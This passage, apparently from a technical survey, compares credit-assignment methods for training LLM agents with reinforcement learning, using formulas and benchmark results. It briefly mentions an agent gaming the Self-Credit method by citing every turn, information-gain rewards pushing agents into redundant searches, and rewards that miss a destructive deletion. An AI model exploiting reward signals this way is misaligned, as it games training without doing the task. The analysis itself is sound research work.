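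A response may also explain how to do better, as when a user says that the agent should have checked a file first. The judge turns this correction into a short hint. Training then compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the hint, and shifts the model towards the tokens that the hint makes more likely. In simulations where three users with different preferences shared one model, satisfying each user's preferences took an average of 10.3 sessions with votes and hints together, 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. The method suits an assistant whose users comment on its work, but an agent that works for hundreds of calls without a user rarely gets such corrections.

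### Rubrics for software repairs

A rubric can give the judge an advance description of good work on a particular task. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a rubric for each software issue. The rubric lists the files and functions the agent should examine, the kind of change it should make, behaviour to avoid (such as repeating useless tests) and a reasonable number of steps. For the export task, one criterion might be that the agent reads the settings for the live export.

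The judge scores how well an attempt meets each criterion, q_k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the scores using the criteria's weights, w_k:

s = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_Kq_K

The judge is trained on pairs of attempts. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed; in others, both were plausible and a separate language model, given the rubric, selected one. The loss is lower when the judge scores the passing or selected attempt above the other.

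During reinforcement learning, the judge does not score individual steps, even though the method calls it a process reward model. It reads the completed attempt and gives a single score *s*, which enters the reward as follows:

R = (1 − γ) · s if the tests fail, and R = γ + (1 − γ) · s if they pass

γ is a constant between ½ and 1. If it were 0.8, failed attempts would score between 0 and 0.2 and successful ones between 0.8 and 1, so a failed attempt could never outscore a successful one, whatever its rubric score. The judge can rank an attempt where the agent read the right file above one where it did not, but under GRPO it cannot give call 7 less credit than calls 1 to 6.

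This ranking is most useful when every rollout in a group fails. In such a group, however, the rubric score alone determines the update. It does so at full strength, because Han and colleagues divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the small factor (1 − γ). The safeguard against rewarding a well-presented failure therefore works only when the group contains at least one success.

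When the history no longer fits in the model's context, SWE-TRACE keeps the most recent steps and copies selected earlier ones word for word, including the step numbers, the agent's actions and the tools' output. It selects a step if its score is high or differs sharply from the previous step's score, and the model that compares attempts can also mark steps as important. A verbatim copy of call 7 would show that the date format came from the retired export's settings, which the summary "date format confirmed from configuration file" left out. But that evidence would still be lost if the judge did not identify call 7 as important.

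On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues checked by people, adding the rubric score raised the share of issues solved from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Each model solved roughly 12 to 14 more issues and used about 10% fewer tokens. The trained models averaged 67 and 70 actions per issue, so this is the clearest evidence for any of these judges on trajectories longer than 50 steps.

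Han and colleagues do use the judge on individual steps once the agent is trained. The agent proposes several next actions, the judge scores the attempt so far with each one added, and the agent carries out the best. This raised the larger model's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Choosing among several complete attempts reached 69.9%, but took 64 minutes per issue, compared with 37 for the step-by-step search. For the smaller model, the step-by-step search added only 1.8 points. The model that writes the rubric also receives the issue's test suite. If that includes the tests that decide the benchmark result, the search relies on information that would be unavailable in ordinary use.

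The improvement over the baseline was largest on issues that took the most tokens. The comparison tests the whole system, including training on shorter example solutions and the guided search, so the rubric score may not be what helped on the longest attempts.

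## The case for comparing rollouts from the same point

A trained judge estimates the value of a step by reading about it. The alternative is to test the step by returning the agent to the point just before it, having the agent do something else, and comparing how the attempts end. If the export agent succeeds far more often after reading the live settings at call 7 than after reading the retired ones, nobody has to judge call 7 itself. The comparison relies only on the final test, which supporters of outcome supervision already trust.

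### What a fair comparison requires

Zhang sets out the conditions for such an experiment. Let *z* be everything that could affect the rest of the attempt, including the files, the running programs and what the agent has read. Let *a* be the action under test and *a′* an alternative drawn from a stated set. The effect of *a* is

Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′) | same z]

We can estimate Δ by restoring *z*, taking action *a* and letting the attempt finish, then doing the same with *a′*, and averaging the difference in reward over many such pairs. This estimate is unbiased if both actions are possible in that state and both branches follow the same policy afterwards, with the same step limit, test of success and treatment of chance events. "Unbiased" means that the errors average out over enough repetitions.

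The answer depends on the choice of *a′*. In the earlier example, the success rate was 10% after misreading the file and 70% after reading it correctly, so the misreading has an effect of −0.6 compared with a correct reading. Compared with the policy's usual mix of the two, its effect is −0.3, which is the advantage from the first section. Both figures are correct for their respective comparisons.

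Comparing two recorded attempts that passed through the same state gives weaker evidence than restoring that state and running new attempts from it. With recorded attempts, Zhang's result also requires that nothing hidden influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and that the policy sometimes takes each action. Without these assumptions, it may be impossible to know even whether an action helped or hurt, as in the hidden-coin example.

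### Continuations from every step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, ran this kind of experiment on maths solutions. From each step of a solution, the current model writes K new continuations, η₁ to η_K. Their average reward estimates the value at that step, and the change in value from one step to the next is the advantage:

V̂(s_t) = [R(η₁) + … + R(η_K)] / K

Â_t = V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

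K was 9 by default. The method uses the continuations only to measure value, and trains the model on the original solutions. It beat both PPO and GRPO on two maths datasets, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But both models needed fewer iterations, so the smaller one reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took, and the larger one in about two-thirds.

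When Kazemnejad and colleagues offered PPO's critic five possible next steps in the same experiments, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in final rewards, about the same range as T1's critic. A critic can probably do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't compare two steps in the same problem. The PPO critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of the continuation estimates shrank as the result became more settled.

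For an agent, continuations take far more resources because each one makes new tool calls. In a 100-step attempt, a continuation has about 50 calls left on average, so running eight from every step takes 100 × 8 × 50 = 40,000 calls for one trajectory. At a success rate of 50%, each estimate still has a standard error of √(0.25/8), or about 18 percentage points. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 25 points. Reducing that error to the size of a typical step's effect takes about 200 continuations per step, as calculated earlier, or a million calls for this trajectory.

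### Branches that share a beginning

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by training on the continuations as well as measuring with them. Their method, Tree-GRPO, builds a small tree from each attempt:

1. The agent makes M complete attempts at a task.
2. The method picks N steps at random from each attempt, leaving out the final answer.
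3. From each of those steps, the agent continues to the end, which creates a new rollout with the same beginning.

A new branch starts halfway through an attempt on average, so it takes about half as much compute as a full attempt. Two full attempts with two branches each therefore give six rollouts for about the compute of four full attempts.

Tree-GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average in its own tree and with the average across all trees, divides each difference by the standard deviation, and adds the two results. Suppose one export attempt misreads the file at call 7 and fails, while a second rollout that branches off after call 6 reads it correctly and passes. If the tree contains only these two rollouts, the within-tree comparison gives −1 to the failure and +1 to the success. Both rollouts share calls 1 to 6, so the credits for those calls largely cancel, and the remaining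 credit falls on the calls after the split.

With a budget of about four full attempts per question, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way answered 36.8% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 31.8% after GRPO. When Ji and colleagues kept the trees but made comparisons only across all rollouts, the score was 33.8%. About two of the five points came from having more rollouts, and about three from comparing branches within a tree. Training collapsed when they used only comparisons within trees, because at this budget each tree had just three rollouts, too few for a stable average. Across five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the gain over GRPO ranged from 1.4 to 10.1 points.

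These attempts were very short, with 2.4 tool calls per question under GRPO and 3.0 under Tree-GRPO. The only tool was a search engine, which mostly searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Since searching doesn't change that copy, the agent could restart from any step by rereading the text so far. Rereading the text would not be enough to restart the export repair.

The choice of branch point matters more in long attempts. Branching from call 6 tests the misreading, which can't be done from call 30 because every branch from there already contains it. *TreeHCA* (2026) describes newer methods that use the model's token probabilities to branch where the model was uncertain. These methods could avoid many wasted branches, but they would be unlikely to branch at the misreading if the agent was confident when it made it.

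### GiGPO: actions taken in the same state

Rollouts of one task often pass through the same state without any deliberate branching, as when several attempts open the same web page. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences. Their method, GiGPO, waits until a group of rollouts has finished, finds every state that occurred more than once, and compares the actions that followed it. If the only reward comes at the end, an action's return is

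return = γ^(calls left after the action) × final reward

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The action's step advantage is its return minus the average return of all actions taken in that state. GiGPO adds this to the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage, with equal weight in the experiments. Some versions also divide by a standard deviation, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose four export rollouts all reach the state before call 7, with the fault reproduced and no files changed. Rollouts 1 and 4 then read the live settings, while rollouts 2 and 3 read the retired ones. Rollout 3 later undoes its edits, returns to the same state and reads the live settings. Only rollouts 1 and 3 pass, so the average final reward is 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the five visits to this state, two of them by rollout 3, have an average return of 0.28.

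| Visit | Settings read | Calls left | Final reward | Return | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout 1 | Live | 10 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.32 | +0.82 |
| Rollout 2 | Retired | 40 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.78 |
| Rollout 3, first visit | Retired | 30 | 1 | 0.21 | −0.07 | +0.43 |
| Rollout 3, second visit | Live | 10 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.32 | +0.82 |
| Rollout 4 | Live | 20 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.78 |

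GRPO would give +0.5 to every call in rollout 3. GiGPO gives that rollout's reading of the retired settings less credit than its later reading of the live ones, although the earlier reading still gets a positive score because the rollout passed. Rollout 4 read the live settings and failed for another reason, but its reading gets −0.78, the same as the reading of the retired settings in rollout 2. Averaged over the visits, reading the live settings gets +0.28 and reading the retired ones gets −0.18, a gap of 0.46 compared with 0.17 under GRPO.

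The discount gives the two visits in rollout 3 different credit. With γ = 1, both would have a return of 1. But a discount also weakens the signal in long attempts. If a success comes 100 calls after an action, the action's return is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which is barely different from a failure's return. A long task needs a discount much closer to 1, or division by the standard deviation to restore the scale.

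The two visits in rollout 3 also differ in what the agent has seen, which GiGPO does not account for. By the second visit, the agent has already seen the retired settings fail, so it is more likely to succeed whatever it does next. Although the files are the same, the agent's history has changed, so the second visit does not count as a restored state under Zhang's conditions.

GiGPO's extra calculations took 0.54 seconds per training iteration, compared with about 363 seconds for everything else, and needed no further tool calls.

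### ProxMO: similar states instead of identical ones

Requiring identical states leaves many steps with nothing to compare against. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, instead weight other states by how similar they are. Their method, ProxMO, represents the text of each state by its words, giving rare words more weight, and calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of states. The baseline for a step in rollout *i* is then a weighted average of the returns in all rollouts of the task:

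B_i = Σ_j w_ij · R_j, with w_ij proportional to e^(similarity of i and j / 0.1)

The step advantage is R_i − B_i, where the baseline B_i is a weighted average of returns that includes the rollout's own. With eight rollouts, if the seven other states each have a similarity of 0.9, they get about 10% of the weight each and the rollout's own return gets 28%. If their similarity is only 0.5, the rollout's own return gets about 95%. The baseline then nearly equals that return, so the step advantage is close to zero and ProxMO behaves much like GRPO.

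As written, the formula compares only steps with the same number, so it shares OpenClaw-RL's problem with rollouts that progress at different speeds. Text similarity can also miss an important difference. A script with the wrong date format has almost the same text as one with the right format, so ProxMO would use each as a baseline for the other. Calls after the misreading would then receive some of the penalty for it.

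ProxMO also adjusts the rollout-level advantage for task difficulty, giving rare successes slightly more weight and rare failures slightly less. At the published settings, this changes an advantage by at most 2.3%. In an experiment on household tasks, removing the similarity weighting hurt performance more than removing this adjustment.

### MileGPO: milestones found in the rollouts

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on GraphGPO, which merges all rollouts of a task into one map of states and the actions between them. GraphGPO gives an action more credit if it leads to a state fewer steps from success on this map. This rule gave the same credit to 72.7% of pairs of actions taken from the same state on the shopping site WebShop, and to 54.4% of such pairs on the household tasks in ALFWorld.

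MileGPO breaks such ties by identifying milestones. Suppose four of eight export rollouts read the live settings and three of them pass, while only one of the four that misread the file passes. The state after a correct reading has a success rate of 75%, compared with 50% for the whole group, so it is a strong candidate for a milestone. The choice also depends on how many successful rollouts visited the state and how well connected it is on the map. A state becomes a *trap* if it appears only in failed rollouts and either appears in several of them or recurs within one. An action earns extra credit for moving towards a milestone and loses credit for moving towards a trap.

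A state may be common in successful rollouts without contributing to their success, so MileGPO also checks each milestone locally. It checks whether the action that led to the milestone made progress, and compares that action's success rate with those of other actions taken from the same state. In the example, the correct reading has a success rate 50 percentage points higher than the misreading. Qian and colleagues note that this comparison does not estimate a causal effect.

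The checks improved results on both benchmarks. With all milestones weighted equally and no local check, the method solved 89.7% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, slightly less than GraphGPO on both. Weighting milestones by the strength of their evidence raised these figures to 90.9% and 77.2%, and adding the local check raised them to 94.6% and 78.6%.

### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

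The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 models. Each study used its own training setup. The ALFWorld results from Qian and colleagues are for unfamiliar tasks.

| Study | Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| | GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | GRPO | 70.3% | 52.2% | 79.8% | 67.2% |
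| | GiGPO | 85.2% | 62.3% | 89.5% | 74.8% |
| | ProxMO | 90.6% | 67.1% | 94.5% | 76.5% |
| Qian and colleagues | GiGPO | 90.2% | 76.2% | not tested | not tested |
| | GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% | not tested | not tested |
| | MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% | not tested | not tested |

Comparing actions from the same state clearly helped on both benchmarks, but the ranking of the newer methods is less certain. GiGPO's WebShop score with the smaller model varies from 62.3% to 76.2% between studies, a larger difference than any newer method's gain over GiGPO in the table. Qian and colleagues trained for longer than earlier studies because they found that the original setups had not converged. Their run of GraphGPO scored 74.8% on WebShop, but its developers had reported 78.65%, about the same as MileGPO's score. In the developers' results, GiGPO beat GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld but only 2.5 on WebShop.

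### When states do not recur

ALFWorld and WebShop suit these methods unusually well. A simulated house has a limited number of rooms and objects, and the agent sees the same text each time it returns to one. In early rollouts, about 74% of steps on both benchmarks started from a state that other rollouts had also visited. Some of this repetition came from poor behaviour, such as going in loops. As the agent in Feng and colleagues' experiment improved, most groups of matching states shrank to six to eight members, with eight rollouts per task. The rollouts had become more alike. If all eight take the same action in a state, there is no other action to compare it with.

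Open-ended work has the opposite problem. Two export rollouts may reach different states at their first edit because one names a variable differently. Even identical files can look different if the tool prints the time. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the rule that GiGPO needs here to decide whether two states are equivalent. A strict rule will find few matches in the export task, while a loose one may treat a folder with a spare copy of the old files as equivalent to a folder without one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to detect in complex environments. If the rule is so strict that no states match, GiGPO reduces to GRPO, so the rule neither helps nor harms.

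*CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that state grouping and branching give up the simplicity or scalability that made GRPO attractive, and that a learned critic suits long tasks better. A critic can estimate the value of a state that occurs only once, but it has to generalise from other states. The critic in the maths experiments could explain most of the variance in rewards and still fail to rank the available steps correctly. CAPO's critic scores whole actions instead of tokens, which removes one source of error but does not guarantee a correct ranking.

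### What replay can restore

A live website is hard to rewind because the page may have changed, the site may show different versions to different visitors, and a service may refuse repeated requests. If an agent sends an email again, the recipient has already received the first one. A model can predict what would have happened instead, but Zhang classifies the resulting credit as relative to that model unless someone checks it against real branches.

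Re-feeding the text does not restore even the language model exactly. The way the software batches its work affects the order of calculations, which slightly changes the rounding and therefore the model's probabilities. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on grade-school maths problems, at tokens where the model was nearly undecided between two options. With a 7-billion-parameter model and four continuations per option, re-feeding changed whether the estimated credit was positive, zero or negative in 33.8% of eligible cases. Repeating a run from the model's saved internal state changed it in 15.1%.

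Most of these changes were to or from zero, and the errors averaged about zero. The errors should therefore have little effect on training that combines many estimates, but choosing "critical" tokens from individual estimates is unreliable. Software that fixes the order of calculation removed the disagreement completely. This makes the model's side of a replay repeatable, but it doesn't restore files or websites.

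### Snapshots of a sealed environment

When an agent works in a sandbox (a sealed test machine), a snapshot can restore the files and, if it includes memory, the running programs. Researchers could take a snapshot before call 7 of the export task and run many continuations from it, some with the correct reading and some with the misreading. The comparison can meet Zhang's conditions if the machine contains everything that affects the result and the agent gets the same history each time. Repeating branches that should be identical would show how much noise remains, for example from timing differences.

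Snapshots also make it safe to test destructive actions. Researchers could run the attempt with and without the deletion at call 41, then restore the deleted files. But the comparison measures only the effect on the reward, so if the tests never use those files, it would miss the loss, as the final reward would.

Starting from a snapshot avoids repeating earlier calls, but every continuation still has to run to the end. Running sixteen continuations from before call 7 and sixteen from after it would take up to about 1,500 calls, and would estimate the 30-point drop in the chance of success with a standard error of about 14 points. Testing every call in the trajectory this way would take up to about 23,000 new calls, so it makes sense to test only a few. A step judge such as Deng and colleagues' method could propose which calls to test, and continuations from snapshots could then be used to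 check which of them changed the result.

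## The case for working back from the known answer

Running continuations from a snapshot measures what a step was worth, but it takes many new tool calls. During training, the developer often already has the correct answer, because the program that checks the agent's result needs it, and the finished trajectory shows which call found each piece of evidence. Supporters of working backwards argue that the answer and the trajectory are enough to assign credit without new rollouts, recurring states or a model trained to judge steps.

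Hindsight can also separate useful steps from unhelpful ones within a single attempt, which GRPO cannot do. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *STAMP* that 7.0% of steps in failed web search attempts still turned up evidence for the correct answer, while 83.5% of steps in successful attempts turned up none.

### How TRACE measures progress

TRACE, the July 2026 method that Tao and colleagues developed for search agents, divides an attempt at its tool calls. The state S_k contains the question and the first *k* calls with their results. To score a state, the method appends the opening of a final answer and has a frozen language model compute the probability of the correct answer, y\*, as the continuation. The frozen model is a copy of the agent from before training. It writes nothing and only supplies probabilities, which the method averages over the tokens of the answer:

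ℓ_k = (1/|y\*|) · Σ_t log π_ref(y\*_t | S_k, earlier tokens of y\*)

This number is negative and rises towards 0 as the answer becomes easier to predict. The remaining gap is d_k = −ℓ_k + 0.1, where the 0.1 keeps the gap above zero. The value of a state and the credit for the next call are then

V(S_k) = log(d₀ / d_k)

δ_k = V(S_{k+1}) − V(S_k) = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

"Value" here means how predictable the answer has become to the frozen model, whereas in the first section it meant the agent's expected final reward.

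The logarithm makes credit depend on the fraction of the gap that a call closes. Narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns log 2, or 0.69, while narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02, even though the raw log-probability changes by 0.1 in both cases.

Suppose an agent has to name the venue of a boxing match. Its first call finds a list of relevant pages, its second repeats the search in other words, and its third opens a page that names the venue. The gap falls from 3.0 to 2.0 after the first call, stays there after the second, and falls to 0.5 after the third. This means the frozen model's typical probability for each token of the answer rises from about 6% to 15% and then to 67%.

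| Call | Gap before | Gap after | One-step credit | Credit with a three-call window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First search | 3.0 | 2.0 | log 1.5 = 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 2. Repeated search | 2.0 | 2.0 | log 1 = 0 | 0.62 |
| 3. Opening the page | 2.0 | 0.5 | log 4 = 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Total | | | log 6 = 1.79 | 2.5 |

### Redundant calls and the window

The one-step credits add up to log 6 because every intermediate gap cancels:

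log(3.0/2.0) + log(2.0/2.0) + log(2.0/0.5) = log(3.0/0.5) = log 6

The agent could repeat its search twenty times and the total credit would still be log 6. A call that made the answer less predictable would get negative credit, and reversing that change later would only cancel the loss. The total rises only if the answer is more predictable at the end of the attempt.

To pass credit back to earlier searches, TRACE averages these credits over the window of calls described earlier. With the published settings, a window of K = 3 calls and a discount of 0.8, the credit for a call in the middle of an attempt is

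c_k = (δ_k + 0.8 · δ_{k+1} + 0.64 · δ_{k+2}) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64)

Near the end of an attempt, the window contains fewer calls and the divisor shrinks to match, which breaks the cancellation. In the example, the final discovery has a weight of 1 for call 3, 0.8/1.8 for call 2 and 0.64/2.44 for call 1, or 1.71 in total. The progress made by call 1 has a weight of only 0.41, since no earlier call shares in it. The total score therefore depends on where the progress falls. The repeated search raises that score from 2.2 to 2.5 and receives 0.62 itself. A second repetition would not raise the total further, so the inflation is limited in this example.

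TRACE combines this credit with the ordinary GRPO advantage, A:

advantage of a call = A + 0.2 · (c + f · A)

The factor *f* is zero except for the last three calls, where it is 1.02, 1.28 and 1.6. If half of the rollouts in a group succeed, a successful one has A = 1, and the three calls in the example get 1.31, 1.38 and 1.60. The repeated search gets slightly more credit than the useful first one. In a failed rollout with the same calls, they get −1.10, −1.13 and −1.04, so even the call that found the answer is penalized, though slightly less than the other two.

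TRACE differs most clearly from GRPO when every rollout in a group fails. A is then zero, but TRACE still gives the three calls 0.11, 0.12 and 0.28.

### TRACE compared with plain GRPO

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that require evidence from at least two documents. In each attempt, the agents could make up to 60 calls to search a fixed collection, open a document or find text within it. The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with its own fixed document collection. The other three benchmarks used the live web.

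| Method | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average of four | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Final rewards alone account for about four-fifths of the rise from 7.2 to 35.6, and the proportion is similar for the 30-billion-parameter model. Step credit adds about six points over GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus. For the larger model, it beats GSPO by about three points. GSPO is a GRPO variant that computes its update from whole sequences instead of single tokens. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from matching states, did worse than GRPO, as one would expect if search agents rarely return to the same state. On BrowseComp, one of the live-web benchmarks, the gains over GRPO were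 smaller, from 5.1 to 6.7 and from 10.8 to 12.9.

The ablations, all with the smaller model on BrowseComp-Plus, mostly support the design. Scoring calls by the raw change in log-probability gave 32.4, dividing that change by the remaining gap gave 34.6, and the log-ratio gave 35.5. Turning off the window credit reduced the score to 30.0, the same as GRPO's, and using the longest window tested reduced it to 28.9, which is consistent with long windows adding noise. Replacing the frozen model with a checkpoint from step 200 of training made little difference (36.1). Each ablation was a single training run, so gaps of a point or so may be due to chance.

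### Information gain in a controlled test

TRACE builds on an earlier idea, usually called *information gain*. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2026) introduced IGPO, which rewards each turn by the raw change in the correct answer's log-probability and combines this with a reward for the final result. IGPO takes the probability from the model in training instead of a frozen copy. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object in *ABSeeker* that the credit IGPO assigns therefore fluctuates as the model changes.

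Wang et al. report that IGPO consistently beat strong baselines. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) reimplemented IGPO and three other methods using the same data, documents and code. IGPO scored lower than training on final results alone in four of five settings. The difference was negligible with Qwen3-8B (49.1% compared with 49.5%) but large with a Qwen2.5 model that had no instruction training (29.7% compared with 45.5%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's probabilities were too noisy to measure progress.

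With Qwen3-8B, IGPO's agent also searched more, averaging 3.0 searches per question compared with 1.7 for outcome-only training. In a closer look at the same models, 40% of the documents IGPO's agent retrieved were ones it had already seen, compared with 4% for the outcome-only agent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to information gain dominating the update when the final reward is close to zero, which pushes the agent to keep searching. Raw changes in log-probability cancel in a sum just as log-ratios do, but cancellation alone is not enough to prevent redundant searches because it leaves them neither rewarded nor penalized.

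These tasks allowed only four tool calls by default, and TRACE differs from IGPO in its frozen model, its log-ratio and its small weight on step credit. The test is therefore a reason for caution about the general approach, but it did not evaluate TRACE. Xie et al. (2026) report better results on similar tasks with *TIPS*, which also rewards turns for information. A 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match score was 11.8% higher in relative terms than with PPO.

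### HCAPO: which actions fit the successful outcome

Hindsight can start from a successful outcome instead of the text of an answer. Suppose we learn that an attempt succeeded. Actions that helped it succeed should now look more likely than they did before, while irrelevant ones should look no more likely. Classical hindsight credit assignment expresses this as a ratio:

ρ = h(a | s, final state) / π(a | s)

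The denominator is the policy's ordinary probability of taking the action, and *h* is the action's probability given how the attempt ended. Multiplying ρ by the discounted final reward gives an estimate of the action's value.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models in a method called HCAPO. HCAPO puts the successful outcome into the agent's prompt and has the same model compute the probability of each action it took. This requires no new text or tool calls and took about 8.3% of training time. HCAPO then adds the resulting step score to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it sets negative step scores to zero, so a pointless action gets no bonus but still receives the positive GRPO advantage.

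| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |

HCAPO clearly beat GRPO, but for the 7-billion-parameter model its lead over GiGPO was within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues also took the baseline figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning those experiments. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised the 7B model's result on ALFWorld to 96.9%. On WebShop, HCAPO's agents took about 5.8 steps per attempt by the end of training, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

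HCAPO approximates the ratio in the formula by dividing each action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability over the attempt, because Tan and colleagues consider the ordinary probability intractable. This can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the export agent reads the error log, which has a probability of 0.9 with or without hindsight, and then checks which settings are live, which has a probability of 0.1 without hindsight and 0.3 with it. The true ratios are 1 and 3, so the check deserves more credit. But the average hindsight probability is 0.6, so HCAPO's ratios are 1.5 and 0.5 before any limits apply, and reading the log gets more credit.

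If failure earns zero, the method also gives no credit to individual steps in a failed attempt, because zero times any ratio is zero. TRACE can still credit a useful search in such an attempt.

### Self-Credit: the calls an agent cites

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) derives credit from the summaries that an agent writes when its context fills up. The method prompts the agent to cite, by number, the earlier turns that contained critical evidence, both when it writes a summary and at the end of the attempt. The cited turns are candidates for extra credit.

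An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method checks the citations against other rollouts of the same task. It treats two searches as matching if they return mostly the same documents, and then adjusts the advantage of each cited turn.

| Rollouts that cite a matching turn | In a successful rollout | In a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successes, no failures | Largest boost | Does not apply |
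| Both successes and failures | No change | No change |
| At least two failures, no successes | Does not apply | Larger penalty |
| Too few to tell | Ordinary boost | No change |

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 747 BrowseComp-Plus questions and tested them on the other 83. Two of their baselines also manage long histories. SUPO trains with summaries but gives every turn the same credit, while ECHO keeps selected turns and credits them in successful rollouts.

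| Method or variant | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| SUPO | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| ECHO | 32.1% | 41.4% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| Without comparison across rollouts | 28.9% | 41.0% |
| Without the larger penalty for repeated failures | 26.5% | 34.9% |
| With random turns in place of cited ones | 32.5% | 38.6% |

The gain over GRPO reflects two changes, because GRPO had no way to manage a long history. SUPO is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it is 8.5 points for the smaller model and 10.1 for the larger. With 83 questions, each is worth 1.2 points, so the 5.6-point lead over ECHO is fewer than five questions on average.

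Citations alone did little for the smaller model. It scored higher with random citations and a comparison across rollouts than with its own citations and no comparison. Without the larger penalty for repeated failures, it searched excessively and did not settle on an answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the outcomes of other rollouts, and the citations mainly help by narrowing down which turns to compare.

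The matching rule would probably miss the decisive step in the export task. Successful and failed rollouts open the same configuration file at call 7 and differ only in which settings they take from it. If both kinds of rollout cite the call, the method labels it mixed and leaves its credit unchanged.

### Tracing evidence to the call that found it

Another approach starts from the evidence behind the answer. Xu and colleagues generate each training question together with a graph of the names and relationships an agent has to discover. When the agent submits its answer with citations, GPT-5.1 checks whether each cited page supports an item in the graph. STAMP then credits the call that first returned the page's URL, even if the agent did not open the page until later.

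Each supported item is worth 0.03, split equally among the pages that support it, and no call can earn more than 0.10. If *c* is a call's credit and A its rollout's GRPO advantage, the new advantage is

A · (1 + c) if A is positive, and A · (1 − c) if A is negative

A call with a credit of 0.06 in a failed rollout with A = −1 would get −0.94. The method can reduce a penalty but never turn it into a reward. The total credit depends on the number of items in the graph, so extra calls cannot increase it.

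With a 30-billion-parameter model, STAMP raised GRPO's score from 18.9 to 20.9 on BrowseComp, from 30.8 to 36.3 on its Chinese counterpart and from 70 to 73 on xbench, another search benchmark. But the result depended heavily on the settings. On BrowseComp, lowering the cap from 0.10 to 0.05 gave 17.9, and raising it to 0.15 gave 16.3, both worse than plain GRPO. These small changes to the advantages had a surprisingly large effect, and some of the differences may come from variation between training runs.

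To train their agent, ABSeeker, Lu and colleagues give a language model the question and its answer. The model searches the web and reconstructs the clues that connect them, so no graph has to be made in advance. A language model given a second prompt then scores each step of the agent's attempt against those clues. Each step's score starts at 1.0 and must end between 0 and 2.

| What the step does | Change in score |
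|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the correct answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

An empty search keeps its score of 1.0, which avoids treating reasonable exploration as a mistake. The step scores replace the final reward, and each step also receives a share of later scores, discounted by a factor of 0.25 per step. The score for the final answer therefore has a weight of only 1.6% three steps earlier. Credit for early calls comes almost entirely from the scorer, so little would correct consistent errors in its scores.

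When both started from the same supervised model with 4 billion parameters, ABSeeker's method reached 37.3% on BrowseComp and GRPO reached 33.5%. ABSeeker's method also gained 2.0 to 5.0 points on four other benchmarks. Its attempts could run to 200 turns, and 800 of its 1,000 training questions had taken at least 100 turns.

Both methods still rely on a judge model, but checking whether a page supports a stated fact mostly requires reading, which is easier than judging a step without help. In a human review of 200 trajectories, STAMP's judge was correct about 96% of the time when deciding whether a page supported a name.

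### When a predictable answer is the wrong measure

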